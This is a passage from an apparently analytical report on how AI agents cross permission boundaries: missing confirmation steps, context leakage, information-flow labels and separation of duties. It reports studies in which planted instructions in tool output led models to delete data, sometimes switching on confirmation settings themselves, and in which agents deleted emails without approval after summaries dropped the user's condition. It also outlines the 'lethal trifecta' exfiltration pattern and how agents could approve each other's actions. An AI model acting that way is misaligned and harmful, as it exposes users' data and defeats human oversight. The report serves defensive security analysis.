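The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions and is mainly useful in practice. An engineer can test each boundary for lost restrictions, and an investigator can find the boundary where a restriction was lost. The proof also assumes that every effect passes through a checkpoint and that each tool's list of possible effects is complete. Wei and Xiong have not measured their model in operation. They note that neither MCP nor A2A, a protocol that agents use to pass tasks to each other, has built-in fields for the information a faithful translation needs.

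A faithful translation can preserve only the restrictions it is given. It would not have stopped the manager's staffing update, because the update broke a rule that was in a handbook but not in any system's policy.

### When neither side asks for confirmation

A requirement that a person approve dangerous actions can also go unenforced when two systems are involved. The MCP specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, but it doesn't say which component must ask for approval. The *host*, the application where the user works with the agent, can show a prompt before it forwards a call. The server can ask through *elicitation*, a question that the host relays to the user, but not every host supports this.

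*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines both hosts and servers. It describes a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, hosts already control destructive calls. Many hosts do not control these calls.

For the server side, the researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry, the 200 with the most stars and 800 chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A rule-based program flagged likely candidates. Two language models from different companies read the code behind 366 of them, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 269 destructive tools. Two people checked 60 of the 366 tools and agreed with the models' rating of the confirmation step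 for 58 of them.

The rule-based program missed most destructive tools, so the researchers also listed every tool in 40 of the repositories to correct their estimate. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Most of the remaining tools accept a confirmation that the model can supply itself.

On the host side, *AI coding agents* traced the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source products. Of these, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 toolkits for building agents. The researchers then paired each of the 269 tools with each application. In 60.7% of the pairs, weighted to represent the registry, the agent did not have to wait for a person's approval.

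That figure depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source products, whose behaviour was taken from documentation, lowers it to 47.5%. Because the figure counts pairs of products in their default settings, it doesn't measure how often users face unapproved calls.

Yao and colleagues calculated what several changes would do for the 25 applications:

| Default behaviour | Destructive pairs with no enforced approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs where the user must approve |
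| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without a person's answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying questions barely helps because most servers never ask any. Changing the hosts' defaults helps far more, but people would have to approve a great many harmless calls, and the study didn't measure whether they would read the prompts. The 5.4% is also too low because it covers only tools that the rule-based program flagged. With the missed tools included, the figure across all 41 hosts is at least 10.6%.

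If every server refused, the gap would close completely, but most of the pairs would stop working. Servers would refuse some calls that the user had already approved in the host, because a server can't see that approval. Yao and colleagues suggest that hosts be able to declare that they obtain human approval, so that a server refuses a call only when nobody was asked to approve it.

The missing prompts matter because models make bad decisions. The researchers planted an instruction to delete an extra note in the output of a harmless test tool, and ran five low-cost models through four agent toolkits. One model never deleted the extra note, and the other four deleted it in 479 of 960 runs. When the tool required a confirmation setting, the models often switched it on themselves, even if the planted text hadn't mentioned it. Stronger models may well be better at resisting planted instructions,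 but a confirmation setting doesn't add human approval if the model controls it.

### The Salesloft Drift breach

A vendor that stores tokens for many customers combines authority on a much larger scale. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, answered visitors on companies' websites. Those companies gave it OAuth tokens for their other systems, especially Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers broke into Drift's cloud environment and took those tokens. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft did not at first explain how the attackers got in or why the tokens were stored there.

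Google told The Hacker News that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. Each had decided separately to connect Drift, and each grant covered only that organisation's data, but whoever controlled Drift's store of tokens held all of the grants at once.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers exported large amounts of Salesforce data between 8 and 18 August. The core Salesforce platform had no flaw. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google eventually advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

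One customer, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), used the chatbot to let website visitors contact it. The integration's credential could also read the text of support cases in Salesforce, where customers had sometimes pasted secrets while asking for help. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. A grant to read support records had therefore exposed credentials for customers' Cloudflare accounts, a separate permission domain. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

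Nothing in these accounts suggests that the chat agent misbehaved. The attackers used its tokens directly, so the breach shows how much access stored grants can give but provides little evidence of how agents choose their actions. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until 23 August, six days after the attackers had copied its support cases in just over three minutes.

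## How data crosses boundaries through an agent's context

An access list protects a file, but once an agent has copied the file's text into its context, the list no longer controls where that text goes. Restricted data can therefore leak without anyone stealing an access token.

### From the folder to the channel

In the staffing example, the folder and the channel each had a check, but neither check controlled what happened between them. Suppose the agent's software adds the note about the engineer's medical leave to the context, alongside the manager's request, the project plan and recent messages from the channel. The model then combines the note with the plan and writes that the March release needs another tester because of the leave.

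The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes everything in the context as "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Rewriting then makes the note harder to trace, because the sentence about the tester appears in neither document and a filter that looks for copied passages would probably miss it.

An agent's context works as a shared channel between systems that are not otherwise connected. Croce and South (2025) point out in *Trivial Trojans* that MCP servers can't communicate directly, and that data passes between them only through the agent's software. In their demonstration, an agent had permission to read a bank balance through one server and to send data through another, which was malicious. The agent passed the balance from the first server to the second.

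### Summaries and memory

A path can also extend beyond one task, because agents keep text for later. When a long session approaches the model's context limit, the software replaces older text with a summary, a step called *compaction*. These summaries tend to include the task but omit its conditions.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13. In a larger set of tests with several summarisers, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

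Most of those summarisers were small or open models, and stronger ones may do better, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found losses with frontier agents too. On long programming tasks, the first summary dropped about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the losses grew with each further compaction. If the manager tells the assistant to keep personnel details out of the channel, a summary may well keep the details and drop the instruction.

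Persistent memory extends the path across sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory on day 1. On day 4, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent writes the forecast into it. Our office assistant could likewise save the engineer's absence as a fact about the team. That memory would remain even if human resources then removed the manager's access to the folder. The assistant could disclose the absence again without opening the folder, so the folder's log wouldn't record it.

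Memory systems often lose track of where a fact came from. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with pairs of conversations containing the same claim. In one, the user stated the claim. In the other, it came only from a source that couldn't authorize acting on it, such as a third-party report. They tried seven ways of writing memories with seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories implied more authority than the source had. The other combination avoided the problem only by saving none of the unauthorized claims.

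The systems discarded 74% of the unauthorized claims, but about two-thirds of those they kept were given too much authority. When the researchers gave models memories with the source removed, the models took the prohibited action in 50.3% of cases and the corresponding permitted action in 49.4%, so who had made the claim hardly affected whether they acted on it. The study concerns what a fact may authorize, not who may read it, but the same rewriting can also remove a confidentiality restriction.

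Even deleting text may not remove its influence. Servers that run language models can keep a cache of calculations on text already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which an agent abandoned part of a session and its software left that text out of later requests. The leftover cache still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache fixed all of them.

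### Labels and the join rule

An *information-flow label* records how sensitive or trusted a piece of data is, and it stays attached to the data and anything derived from it. The idea long predates AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where the information can go next.

In Denning's model, every file, variable and user has a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. The *join* of two classes, written A ⊕ B, is the lowest class that both may flow into. Any value computed from data in classes A and B belongs to A ⊕ B, whatever the computation does. Under suitable assumptions, the classes form a *lattice*, an ordering in which every pair of classes has a join and a highest class that may flow into both.

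If a value derived from a₁, …, aₙ is to flow into b, the model requires:

class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b)

In one of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a set of these categories, and the join of two classes is the union of their sets. Information may flow only to a place whose set includes all of the information's categories. Newer systems add a label for trust, which combines in the opposite direction. Under the rule in *SPA* (2026), a derived value is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input and no more trusted than its least trusted input.

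Suppose an agent summarises three documents:

| Text | Sensitive categories | Trusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personnel note | Medical | Yes |
| Budget sheet | Financial | Yes |
| Supplier's email | None | No |
| Summary of all three | Medical, financial | No |

A project channel that is allowed to hold financial data but not medical data can't receive the summary, which counts as both, but a planning folder allowed to hold both can. A payment tool that accepts amounts only from trusted text must refuse an amount taken from the summary, because the supplier's email could have influenced that amount.

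Labels can also list who may receive each private record, as in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), where a summary inherits the labels of every record it draws on. The rule would have stopped the manager's staffing update if somebody had labelled the personnel folder this way and recorded who could read the channel.

Information can also flow without being copied, by affecting whether something happens. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*. If the assistant leaves the engineer off the duty roster from March onward, the roster contains no words from the note but still reveals something about it. Software can trace these flows in a program because the code shows which conditions control which actions. But a language model's output may depend on anything in its context, and the cautious assumption is that it depends on all of it.

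Under that assumption, once the assistant has opened the personnel folder, everything it writes in that session counts as medical, even a lunch order. Some of the systems Denning discusses worked this way, with labels that could rise but never fall. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

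Zhan and colleagues measured this cost. They gave each memory the least permissive label of any eligible source in the whole conversation, and compared this with labels for the source that actually supported the claim:

| Labels on the memory | Prohibited actions taken | Permitted actions completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Join over the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Correct label for each claim | 5.8% | 53.9% |

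The broad join stopped both useful and prohibited actions. The precise labels did far better, but the researchers had supplied the correct ones. In a separate test of the full process, where a model predicted the labels, prohibited actions fell from 16.9% to zero and task success stayed at about 40%. This is encouraging, but the test used a fixed policy with three kinds of source, which is much simpler than a company's rules about who may read what. Labels also have to be preserved through every summary and memory update, as Shah and Kathrotia stress, because later checks depend on them.

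### Three kinds of crossing

Data that moves through an agent's context can cause trouble in three ways:

- The agent sends private data outward, as when it posts a medical note to a channel with contractors in it.
- Untrusted text influences a trusted action, as when a support ticket leads an agent to restart a server.
- Harmless facts become sensitive when the agent combines them.

Confidentiality labels can catch private data before it leaves, and trust labels can catch untrusted text before it influences an action. Neither helps much when facts are harmless separately but harmful together, because combining data labeled unrestricted produces data that is also labeled unrestricted.

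Denning suggests that a database owner can separately control the flow of names, salaries and name-salary pairs. But the join is the lowest class above both lists, so anyone who may receive both lists may also receive the pairs. The lattice can't express a rule that a person may know each fact but not the combination, so the owner can keep the pairs from someone only by withholding one of the lists.

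*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant preparing a weekly expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It concludes that the user may be looking for another job, and says so in the report, which goes to the user's manager. Nobody attacked the assistant or tampered with its tools. An expense report arguably doesn't need the user's search history, and removing that access would help here.

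Removing access wouldn't help in the benchmark that the researchers built. Each of its 1,000 synthetic cases satisfies three conditions:

- The conclusion is sensitive.
- No single tool result supports it.
- Two or more results together do.

Every result that contributes to the sensitive conclusion also contains something the task needs. Six agents completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. Their combined score for completion and privacy averaged 20.4 out of 100, and three kinds of warning in the prompt raised it by only about 3.4 points.

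Qiao and colleagues say that the benchmark doesn't estimate how often this happens in real use. They wrote the cases so that the pieces of information would fit together, and most office tasks presumably don't involve information that combines this way. The result is better evidence that the tested agents rarely held back a conclusion once they had the information to draw it.

Someone outside the company can also combine the facts. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) studies research agents that work with private documents and search the web. Each query may look harmless, but someone who sees many of them can reconstruct private details. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), separate agents hold partial tables, such as one linking customer numbers to names and another linking the same numbers to products. An adversary who questions both agents can match names to products.

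Database researchers have long known that individually safe queries can reveal protected information when combined. Their remedies include auditing queries and adding noise to the answers. Surapani and colleagues caution that these remedies don't translate directly to agents, which combine many kinds of tool output by reasoning in ordinary language.

### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a quick test for agents based on the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text where the agent will read it, and that text can lead the agent to send private data out.

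The test requires only a list of the agent's tools, but ruling out a capability can be harder than it looks. An email tool reads private messages and also receives text from strangers, and any tool that can load a web address can send data as part of the request. Willison also mentions GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues and private code, and publish proposed changes. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, because no known safeguard reliably stops these attacks.

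The test is useful for finding ways an attacker could steal data, but an agent can pass it and still be dangerous. For example, an agent that reads tickets and restarts servers may have no private data to steal. The office assistant could disclose the medical note even if every document it read came from a trusted colleague, and the job-hunting example can happen without untrusted content. Passing the test rules out one serious combination of the first two crossings, but the test does not cover aggregation.

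### Counting tools and counting flaws

*Parasites in the Toolchain* looked for the same three capabilities in 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model sorted the tools by capability based on their descriptions, and three reviewers checked its answers, which left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then ran these in a real agent application to test whether they could do what their descriptions suggested, and again checked the results by hand.

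| Capability | Tools confirmed | Servers with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| Any of the three | 1,062 (8.7%) | 370 (27.2%) |

Some tools and servers appear in more than one row. The study's main finding is that 27.2% of the servers expose at least one "exploitable" tool, a term that includes tools that fetch web pages or send email exactly as described. The figure doesn't measure how many people have connected a dangerous combination of servers. It may be too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts or credentials that the researchers found hard to obtain.

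The attack tests don't measure real harm either, because the researchers planted the text themselves and set the application to run tools without asking. Data leaked in 36 of 100 attempts across ten chains of tools. A further test tried one chain with several applications and models. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. These models are all more than a year old now. Resisting three fixed prompts also doesn't prove a model would resist an attacker who kept trying new ones.

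A person who has to approve each call might also stop an attack. But the study cites usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones turn on full automatic approval. None of this evidence measures how many people have lost data. That would require incident reports or records from actual use.

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines a much larger collection, 15,452 server repositories, for mistakes in the code. It follows data into and out of tools. A caller's text may reach a sensitive operation, such as running a command. A tool may also return outside text or sensitive internal data, which then enters the agent's context.

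The system found 30 of 32 known vulnerabilities in a benchmark, while the best of four existing tools found 11. In the full collection, it produced 549 groups of candidate flaws. Manual review confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers, or about 0.6% of the repositories. Of these paths, 111 could let an attacker run code, five involved database queries, and two could make the server send requests to places it shouldn't.

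The 0.6% and the 27.2% measure different things, so they don't conflict. Hou and colleagues counted defects that a developer can fix. *Parasites in the Toolchain* mostly counted tools that work properly but become dangerous in combination, so patching each server wouldn't remove the risk. The newer study also leaves out authorization flaws. Its method tracks data returned to the model, but all 118 confirmed paths end in an operation such as running code, so it doesn't estimate how often a server's ordinary output leads an agent to misuse a different server.

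### Moving data is what agents are for

People install agents precisely to move data between systems. Willison calls access to private data "one of the most common purposes of tools in the first place". Croce and South count the ability to combine tools among MCP's core strengths, though they also show how to abuse it. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that the better an agent is at synthesis, the more facts it will derive that no single source contained.

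The objection is right that a general ban on data crossing boundaries would block permitted work. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, switching memory off prevented every prohibited action but also every permitted one. In Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, an agent that can't read the necessary sources can't finish the task. A ban would also push employees back to copying text by hand, which creates the same crossings but leaves fewer records.

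Narrower rules that split work between agents remove some dangerous combinations of permissions while leaving most useful data flows between domains in place. For example, an agent that reads mail from strangers may not need to send anything, and one that handles payroll may not need to browse the web. The split fails if the agents can freely pass text to each other.

The rule for the remaining crossings has to depend on who receives the data and why. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) describes this as the *contextual integrity* view of privacy, under which sending data to the wrong recipient or for the wrong purpose can violate privacy even if the data is accurate. For example, human resources could let the assistant tell a project team when someone will be away, but not why.

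## How agents undermine separation of duties

Limits on recipients control where data goes, but some tasks also need limits on who acts. Separation of duties works only if the names in an access list belong to parties who act independently, but one AI agent can act under several of those names.

### Two keys and four steps

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle for computers. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different parties. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Programs can hold the keys as well as people, since the paper allows for "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals".

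For business, the usual example comes from a 1987 paper by Clark and Wilson about a company buying goods:

1. Order the goods and record the details.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorize the payment.

Clark and Wilson point out that a computer can check whether its records agree with each other, but usually has no sensors to check whether the goods they list exist. Having different people record the order, the delivery and the payment is an indirect way to check the records against the world.

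A company may not need a different person for every step. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that the four steps should require at least three people, and that nobody should be able to both order goods and authorize payment for them.

### The purchase as a formal policy

In their formal version, a task needs n permissions, p₁ to pₙ, and the company chooses a minimum number of people, k, which is more than 1 and at most n. The policy holds if no k − 1 users together have all n permissions. If P(u) is the set of permissions that user u has, then for every choice of k − 1 users:

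P(u₁) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of {p₁, …, pₙ}

Take the purchase with k = 3 and these three employees:

| Employee | Order | Invoice | Receipt | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bob | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | Yes | No | No | No |

Since k − 1 is 2, the policy fails if any two employees together have all four permissions. Alice and Bob do, so it fails, even though nobody can both order and pay. Moving the receipt permission from Alice to Carl would fix the problem, because every pair would then lack one of the four.

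This test checks only current permissions, so it can miss a violation that develops over time. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, Bob places an order, loses permission to place orders, and then gains permission to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, although he never had both permissions at once.

A company can prevent this by finishing or cancelling Bob's open orders before it changes his permissions. It can also record who performs each step of a purchase and refuse a step to anyone who has already done a conflicting one in that purchase. This rule, called dynamic separation of duty, lets Bob place the order in one purchase and authorize payment in another. It resembles the Chinese Wall policy, which restricts what people may read based on what they have already read. Nash and Poland found that real businesses use policies of this kind and that software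 can enforce them efficiently.

Some systems only stop a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't enforce separation of duties, because the same user could place an order in one session, log out, and pay for it in the next. This restriction would be an especially poor safeguard for agents, which often start a new session for each task and can carry a plan between sessions in memory.

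### How hard the rule is to check

Li and colleagues proved that checking the policy is coNP-complete, in contrast to repairing a connection, which is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out violations in every case.

In practice, this is much less bad than it sounds. If k is 2, a program only has to check each user separately. If k is 3, it has to check pairs of users, and there would be roughly 800 million pairs at a European bank that Li and colleagues mention, which has about 40,000 users. The purchase takes less work than that because its four permissions have only 16 possible combinations, so a program can sort the users into at most 16 groups and compare the groups. The hard cases are tasks with many permissions that also require many people.

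Companies often use the simpler control of declaring certain roles mutually exclusive. It's easy to check that no employee has two exclusive roles, but checking that the exclusions enforce the policy is also coNP-complete, even if k is 2 and every exclusion covers just two roles. Li and colleagues translate this check into the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold together. Existing solvers handle most instances of that problem quickly. A company also has to repeat the check only when it changes what its roles can do, not when an employee changes jobs.

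No set of exclusions can enforce separation of duties if a single role has every permission the task needs, as when a company creates a "purchasing agent" role with all four permissions.

It is harder to guarantee that the policy will still hold after permissions change. Next-generation access control (NGAC), an American standard, represents users, resources and their attributes as a graph, and a user can reach a resource if there is a suitable path between them. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (Tan, Davies and colleagues, 2025) examines whether any sequence of allowed changes to the graph could create new access. The paper proves that this problem is coNP-complete under mild assumptions, such as each command making only one change.

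Tan and colleagues also give an algorithm that is much faster than brute force, but separation of duties pushes it close to its worst case. The algorithm goes through the largest sets of connections that can exist together, and mutually exclusive attributes multiply the number of these sets. If 20 users can each have one of three exclusive jobs, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. They haven't tested the algorithm on real policies, which may be easier.

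A company can easily check every night who can complete a purchase, but it may struggle to prove that no future change will break separation of duties. That proof would be more valuable if an agent can change permissions itself, like the coding agent that turned off the rules protecting a branch.

### How agents get around the rule

The most obvious violation is giving one agent's service identity the permissions for every step. This fails the test even with k = 2, and a program would find it immediately if all four permissions were in one access list. But the purchasing, warehouse and payment systems may each have their own list, in which the agent has only one or two permissions.

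NIST covers separation of duties in AC-5, a control in its security catalogue SP 800-53. Under AC-5, organisations document which duties they need to separate and set access permissions accordingly. In the control's discussion section, NIST warns that violations "can span systems and application domains", so organisations should consider all their systems together. NIST also plans versions of the catalogue, called overlays, for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

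An agent that uses several employees' delegated tokens, like the one the clerk and the controller shared, is harder to detect. Suppose Carl now has the receipt permission, so the access list satisfies the policy. Suppose also that Alice, Bob and Carl all connect the same assistant. The assistant orders the goods and records the invoice with Bob's token, confirms the delivery with Carl's, and pays with Alice's. The purchase history names three people, so it also passes the dynamic check. Yet one program controlled all four steps, and an instruction planted in a supplier's email could influence all of them.

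Alice is still a separate party if she reads the details and confirms each payment herself, but not if she connected the assistant months ago and hasn't looked since. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the "unit of accountability", and a log that names only Alice makes her accountable for a decision she didn't make. A better log would record both the employee and the agent, and the company would count the parties to each purchase by agent as well as by employee. Neither is possible if the employees gave the assistant their passwords.

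Agents can also approve each other's work. Suppose a company has two purchasing agents that can both order and pay, and a dynamic check stops either from paying for its own orders. If agent A orders and agent B pays, and then they swap, every purchase passes the check. Two employees could do the same, but they would have to agree to cheat, and either might report the other. Agents can do it without any agreement, as long as each tends to accept requests that look routine. An agent that can create other agents and pass on payment authority could create its own approver.

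### Whether two agents count as two parties

Saltzer and Schroeder allowed programs to hold the two keys needed for access, so two agents can in principle count as two parties. They wanted two keys so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could defeat the protection. This suggests testing whether any one of these could compromise both agents.

Two agents that run on the same model are more likely to make the same mistake. Suppose one agent wrongly accepts 1% of bad invoices, and a second agent that checks its work has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, one bad invoice in 10,000 gets past both. If they always make the same errors, one in 100 does, and the second agent adds nothing. For two agents on the same model, the rate is probably somewhere in between, and giving them different instructions may lower it a little. For filters that inspect data moving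 between security domains, NIST defines independence as using a different code base and supporting libraries, and separate system processes. Two copies of one model with different prompts would probably not meet that standard.

If the ordering and approving agents share inputs, one deception can work on both. A forged delivery note may fool both even if they use different models. Clark and Wilson's point about sensors, that somebody or something has to check the goods, applies here too. The approving agent would need separate evidence, such as a warehouse scan. Shared memory is also a problem because anything the ordering agent writes there can influence the approving agent. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between its users.

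Dividing duties between two agents does not guard against an administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions or use both their credentials, because that person effectively controls both duties. Under a similar rule for people in AC-5, staff who manage access should not also manage the audit records.

Human employees don't pass this test perfectly either, since two clerks can believe the same forged note or obey the same dishonest manager. Whether two agents are independent enough depends on which risks the company is worried about. Two agents running on the same model might be enough to catch random errors, but I would not expect them to stop a supplier who plants text that manipulates that model.

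### Measuring who can act alone

Li and colleagues start from a policy and ask whether a set of permissions satisfies it. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, work in the other direction. They start from a real agent system and find the smallest groups of principals that can bring about each outcome, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace. A principal here can be a user, an agent or a reviewing model. They calculate three measures:

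- *System Authority* is the share of the listed outcomes that the system can achieve at all.
- *Authority Separation* is the smallest number of principals an outcome needs, averaged over the achievable outcomes.
- *Principal Authority* is how much one principal can do. It earns 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one other principal, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The score is the average over all listed outcomes.

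Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations and over 599 outcomes. These are some of the results:

| Product and mode | Achievable outcomes | Average principals needed | Outcomes one principal can achieve alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex, Ask for approval | 597 | 1.467 | 318 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 | 599 |
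| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with Model Review | 552 | 2.837 | 11 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 552 | 1.013 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with Model Review | 552 | 1.993 | 11 |

In Codex's Ask mode, 318 outcomes need only the assistant and 279 also need the user, so the average number of parties needed per outcome is (318 + 2 × 279) / 597, or 1.467. The assistant's score is (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. Switching to Full Access mainly removes the user from those 279 outcomes. It adds only two new outcomes, although its name suggests that the assistant can do more.

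OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from editing files in the normal way, but the agent can still run commands and delegate to other agents, so it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode also removes command access, which cuts the achievable outcomes from 552 to 76.

The study also distinguishes replicated authority from separated authority. Adding a second agent that can make payments by itself replicates authority, because either agent can still pay alone. Authority is separated if the second agent has to approve the first agent's payments. Codex's extra assistants replicate authority, since each has the same score as the main one. In OpenCode, even an agent meant for exploring code can achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Adding a reviewing model to Gemini CLI's Yolo mode separates authority and lowers the assistant's score from 0.916 to 0.468.

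A reviewer can have too much authority. Codex's Auto mode replaces the user with a reviewing model, which can achieve 134 of the outcomes by itself.

These figures describe what is possible in particular versions of the products, not how often it happens or whether it does harm. The true number of required principals could be lower if the researchers missed a route. More importantly for separation of duties, Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a separate principal, regardless of how independent or careful it is. The 2.837 figure for Gemini CLI would be the same even if the reviewer ran on the assistant's own model and approved everything.

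### Splitting writing, approving and running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes agent software with some of this separation built in. One party writes a file, another approves it, and the software runs only what the second party approved.

For example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program, but only a human can approve it. The software stores a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact contents) of the approved Makefile and the scripts it calls. If the agent then changes any of these files, the hash no longer matches and the Makefile won't run until a human approves it again. The agent also can't add arguments when it runs the Makefile.

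Developers can also split the work between two agents. A builder agent writes and compiles the code but can't run the compiled program. A runner agent receives the program from the parent agent, identified by its hash, and can run it but not change it. An instruction that hijacks the builder can therefore make it produce bad code but not run the compiled program. The split is incomplete because compiling can itself execute code, so the build also needs a sandbox without network access.

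The same approach can separate reading private data from sending data out. One agent reads a project's private files but has no network access, another searches the web but can't read the files, and they communicate only by letter. If each letter to the second agent has a fixed length of b bytes, it can reveal at most 8b bits about the files (1,600 bits for a 200-byte letter), however much the second agent then sends. The bound holds only if the agents have no other channel, such as the timing or number of letters, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on this channel.

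Some of these rules apply to every L3M agent. An agent can give permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and only a human can approve a Makefile. The builder and runner, and the two agents that exchange letters, are optional patterns, so L3M lets a human give one agent both the private files and network access.

L3M also has a model review risky calls, but unlike the reviewer in Codex's Auto mode, this model has no tools. By default it is smaller than the agent's model, but if the developer hasn't set one up, the agent's own model reviews the call. The reviewer sees the call and the agent's stated reason for it, but that reason may leave out where a value came from. Eisenach and colleagues treat this review as an extra defence and rely on the permissions as the boundary. They have formal proofs for many individual checks, but not for the safety of a whole session.

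### Where software can do better than people

People aren't especially reliable at keeping duties separate either. Chen and colleagues note that human approvers accept most permission prompts. Dynamic separation of duty is largely record-keeping, so a fixed workflow, a program that sets the order of the steps and who may do each one, can apply the same rule to every purchase. It would refuse Bob's payment for his own order however many times he had changed jobs, and it would record the refusal.

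A workflow could also use L3M's method of approving exact contents. If a manager's approval covers a particular supplier, amount and bank account, an agent that later changes the account number invalidates the approval, even if the manager is too busy to notice the change.

Agents could help small companies most. A firm with two people in its finance office can't meet a three-person rule with its own staff. One person could order, the other could authorize payment, and an agent with its own identity could check every invoice and delivery record. Whether the agent counts as the third party depends on the evidence it gets, but this arrangement is likely to be better than having one of the two people check their own work.

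The workflow provides this benefit only if the agent has no other way to act. OpenCode's Plan mode blocked one way to edit files but left others open. A purchasing workflow would fail the same way if the agent also had a token for the bank's payment system, because the agent could then pay a supplier without creating an order or asking for approval.

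## Paths inside a single software suite

An office suite such as Microsoft 365 combines mail, files, chat and calendars under one vendor, login and contract. Each part has its own owners and sharing rules, so the suite is not a single permission domain. The shared login and contract establish only who the user is and who runs the software.

### One login, several owners

A company that keeps most of its records in one suite might divide them like this:

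| Part of the suite | Who decides who may read it | Who can add text to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mail | The owner of each mailbox | Anyone who knows the address |
| Shared files | The owner of each folder or site | People with editing rights |
| Chat | The owner of each channel | Members of the channel |
| Customer records | The head of sales | Sales staff, and the public through web forms |
| Personnel records | Human resources | Human resources |
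| Support tickets | The IT department | Any employee |

One assistant may work with every part of a software suite, including parts that strangers can write to and parts that they must never read. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, searches a user's mailbox, files, internal sites and chat history for material relevant to a question (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

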